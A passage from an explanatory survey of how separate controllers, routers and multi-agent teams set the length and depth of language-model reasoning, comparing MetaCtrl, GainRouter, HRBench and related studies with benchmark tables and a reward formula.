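The controller has separate stages, but it also works from a short account of the run, while the direct agent carries a full history that exceeded a million characters in the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8. Models have trouble finding relevant details in very long inputs, which may be why direct control stopped improving, but Dahal and colleagues didn't test this. An agent that kept a short account and still chose each action in one call might achieve much of the same gain.

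The agents also had different instructions about when to stop. The direct agent's instructions on ProgramBench were to finish when the implementation was ready. The controller's instructions set four conditions for stopping and otherwise were to continue if another worker would "add more than nothing". With GPT-5.5, the direct agent used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, whereas the separate controller used nearly all of its allowance. Some of the gain from 63.7% to 71.5% may therefore come from an instruction to keep going, which a designer could give to either agent. Persistence is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Opus 4.8 under direct control improved little from doubling its calls.

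The instruction to continue sets no penalty for calls within the budget. That suits a benchmark, where unused calls earn no credit, but a customer who pays for each call would want a stricter rule for continuing.

### A controller that only sets the pace

The controller in *MetaCtrl*, by Zhibin Wen and colleagues, does much less. It assigns no work and contributes nothing to the solution. A reasoning model writes as usual, but at the end of most paragraphs the program pauses it while the controller, a small second model, chooses one of four actions. It can let the reasoner continue, or tell it to keep to the essentials, skip ahead to the answer, or conclude. Every action except "continue" adds one fixed sentence to the reasoner's text. Training doesn't change the reasoner.

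One of the test problems gives a complex number *z* with *z*⁵ = 1 and *z* ≠ 1, and asks for *z* + 1/*z* + *z*² + 1/*z*². Since 1/*z* = *z*⁴ and 1/*z*² = *z*³, this equals *z* + *z*² + *z*³ + *z*⁴, which is −1. Without the controller, the reasoner found the answer early and then confirmed it by several other methods, using 7,043 tokens in total. With the controller, it used 957. The controller prompted it once to be brief, let it continue for three paragraphs, and prompted it to conclude when it reached −1.

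Wen and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight runs per problem in each comparison. Run *i* earns

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,e_i & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad e_i = \frac{L_{\max} - L_i}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct runs on the same problem. If three correct runs take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong run earns −1 however short it is.

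Under this reward, the shortest correct run earns the full bonus whether it saved 100 tokens or 10,000, whereas De Sabbata and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each token. The bonus can also offset some loss of accuracy. A controller that always matched the length of the shortest correct run would earn an average of 1 with only 80% of its answers correct (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1), the same as one that always produced the longest correct run. Doubling the bonus lowers this break-even point to 67%. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 88.0% to 82.0%.

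### Results and the controller's own cost

The controller has 4 billion parameters, and it trained with only one reasoner, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Wen and colleagues then used it unchanged with others. These are averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks:

| **Reasoner** | **Accuracy alone** | **Accuracy with controller** | **Change in length** |
|---|---|---|---|
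| R1 distilled, 7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

All four reasoners wrote about half as much, but the largest didn't become more accurate. Its average fell because of a single problem on the 30-problem AIME 2024, and it improved slightly on the other three benchmarks. The evidence for shorter reasoning is therefore stronger than for better answers. Although Wen and colleagues matched the settings, they took the baseline results from earlier papers, so small differences in accuracy may partly reflect differences between experiments.

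The reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, so training never penalised the controller for the tokens it wrote. This does little harm here because the controller writes only one short line per decision and the designers fixed when it runs, so it can run less often only by shortening the reasoning. Results depend heavily on where the controller runs, however. When it ran every 300 tokens instead of between paragraphs, total length increased on all five benchmarks in that test. When it ran at transition words, length fell by 65% to 84%, but accuracy dropped sharply on most of the benchmarks.

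The reported lengths include the controller's tokens, and Wen and colleagues timed the complete system. With the controller and reasoner on one graphics processor, Qwen3-8B took 16 seconds per MATH-500 problem instead of 32, and Qwen3-14B took 33 seconds per graduate-level science question instead of 96. A small model's one-line decisions add little computation when they save a larger model thousands of tokens. The controller did occupy 18% of the processor's memory, which left less for the reasoner.

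Training mattered more than the controller's size. Wen and colleagues gave the same four actions to much larger models that had not been trained as controllers, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Max. These models nearly always made the 7B reasoner less accurate on the mathematics benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, the reasoner's score on MATH-500 fell from 85.2% to 76.4%. Several of the larger models shortened the reasoning on hard problems too much, as did the small controller before training. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the small controller chose "continue" 0.6% of the time before training and 77.2% afterwards, so it mainly learned not to intervene.

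Dahal and colleagues' controllers helped even though they, too, had no special training. But they could reread earlier work and reason through four stages before each decision, whereas the prompt in Wen and colleagues' test limited the controller to one line with no explanation.

### Choosing between fast and slow thinking

A *router* decides once, before reasoning starts, usually between slow, step-by-step thinking and a quick answer. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GainRouter, a small classifier trained on paired fast and slow runs. It learns to choose slow thinking for questions similar to those that only the slow run solved, and fast thinking for questions similar to those the fast run solved. Training excludes questions that both runs failed, so the router doesn't learn to recognise questions that neither mode can solve, where slow thinking wastes the most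 tokens.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes another router, by Guo and colleagues, which learns to predict the gain from slow thinking after accounting for the extra tokens. It turns on slow thinking only when the predicted gain exceeds a threshold. This comes closer to calculating the value of a computation than the Meta-Reasoning Agent does, because researchers can check the predicted gain against results.

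Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, compared routers with models that set their own depth of thinking. In one condition, a prompt asked the model to judge the question's difficulty and think accordingly. In the other, the same model first acted as a router. With its thinking switched off or set low, it chose a mode in a separate call and then solved the question in that mode. Neither condition involved extra training. The table gives average accuracy and tokens over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

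| **Model** | **Model sets its own depth** | **Router** | **Better of "always think" and "never think"** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.2%, 29,200 tokens | 14.0%, 24,700 | 18.7%, 14,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6%, 12,400 | 44.1%, 14,300 | 42.4%, 5,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 32.9%, 4,000 | 29.2%, 9,100 | 36.4%, 19,700 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 46.3%, 8,200 | 39.2%, 7,400 | 51.5%, 13,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.7%, 3,300 | 68.9%, 2,700 | 67.4%, 3,200 |
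| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.8%, 7,400 | 77.8%, 7,400 | 73.9%, 8,900 |

The router was less accurate than letting the model set its own depth for five of the six models, by 3 to 7 percentage points. The router had to assess each question before any work was done on it, while a model that sets its own depth can continue reasoning if the question turns out to be hard. For three of the models, neither method was as accurate as the better fixed rule, although for two of those three, both methods used far fewer tokens.

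The comparison changed after Ning and colleagues trained both methods on mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-9B, the only model they trained. Reinforcement learning cut the router's token use by 65% and the self-directed model's by 31%, with little change in accuracy. They suggest that a choice between two modes is easier to learn from whether answers are right than the many small choices that determine how long a model reasons.

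### Separate does not mean calculated

Like MetaCtrl, the Conductor in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) is a separate controller that works without estimating value. This 7-billion-parameter model writes instructions for several larger models and decides which of them see each other's work. It directs as much as Meta's controller does, but it learned its strategies by reinforcement learning. In *A²FM* (2025), a router chooses between an instant answer, step-by-step reasoning and tool use, and training improves the router and the three modes together.

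| **System** | **Separate controller?** | **Estimates value at run time?** |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Reasoning Agent (Dahal and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in words |
| Router that predicts gain (*Post-Reasoning*) | Yes | Yes, with a predictor fixed in training |
| *MetaCtrl* | Yes | No, it follows a learned policy |
| Conductor (Nielsen and colleagues) | Yes | No, it follows a learned policy |
| Router in *A²FM* | Partly, since it trains together with the modes | No, it follows a learned policy |
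| Model that sets its own depth (Ning and colleagues) | No | The prompt asks only for a judgement of difficulty |

The router that predicts gain is a borderline case, like Budd and colleagues' robot controller.

### When a controller makes a strong agent worse

Most of the models in these comparisons are well behind the best now available. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered seven models, including newer ones, and 1,514 tasks in which agents answer questions from files, databases and the web. It compared a single agent with a team in which a planner splits up the question, specialists do the work and a verifier accepts or rejects each result.

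| **Behaviour of the single agent** | **Models** | **Effect of the team on accuracy** | **Expense per task** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often answers without looking at the data | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but often gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |
| Investigates thoroughly | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |

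The planner helped most where the model's own control was poor. Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tool, even though its prompt told it to compute answers from the data. Sourati and colleagues tried forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the team, but neither change closed more than 37% of the gap with the team. The single agent tended to run one action and then repeat its original answer, whereas the planner required the specialists to return evidence.

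This fits Dahal and colleagues' ProgramBench results, where GPT-5.5 stopped early under direct control and gained the most from a separate controller. It also suggests that a separate controller may help newer models less, or make them worse, if they already control themselves well. This is uncertain because the tasks differ and, unlike Meta's controller, Sourati and colleagues' planner doesn't rate the value of each step.

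One question in the study asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. GPT-6 Astra alone answered correctly in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the agent reported that the answer could not be determined. But the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers from the three strongest models, and those models expressed less doubt in their answers than when working alone.

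Checking can also lose a correct answer. The Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that further checking had unsettled answers that were already right. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, deliberately produced a similar effect. They gave models draft solutions to probability questions, each with a correct final answer but one wrong count in the working. Qwen3-14B could solve these questions from scratch, but when told to check the draft's counts against the question, it lost 61 of 63 correct answers. It lost 7 when given a general request to check the calculation and a higher token limit.

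A controller could avoid some of this damage if it had a reliable sign of when more reasoning would help. Du and colleagues tested one proposed sign, weak evidence in the question, on the theory that it leaves more room for careful thought. In 15 comparisons across three small models, they found no reliable link between weak evidence and the gain from more reasoning, though the margins of error were too wide to rule one out.
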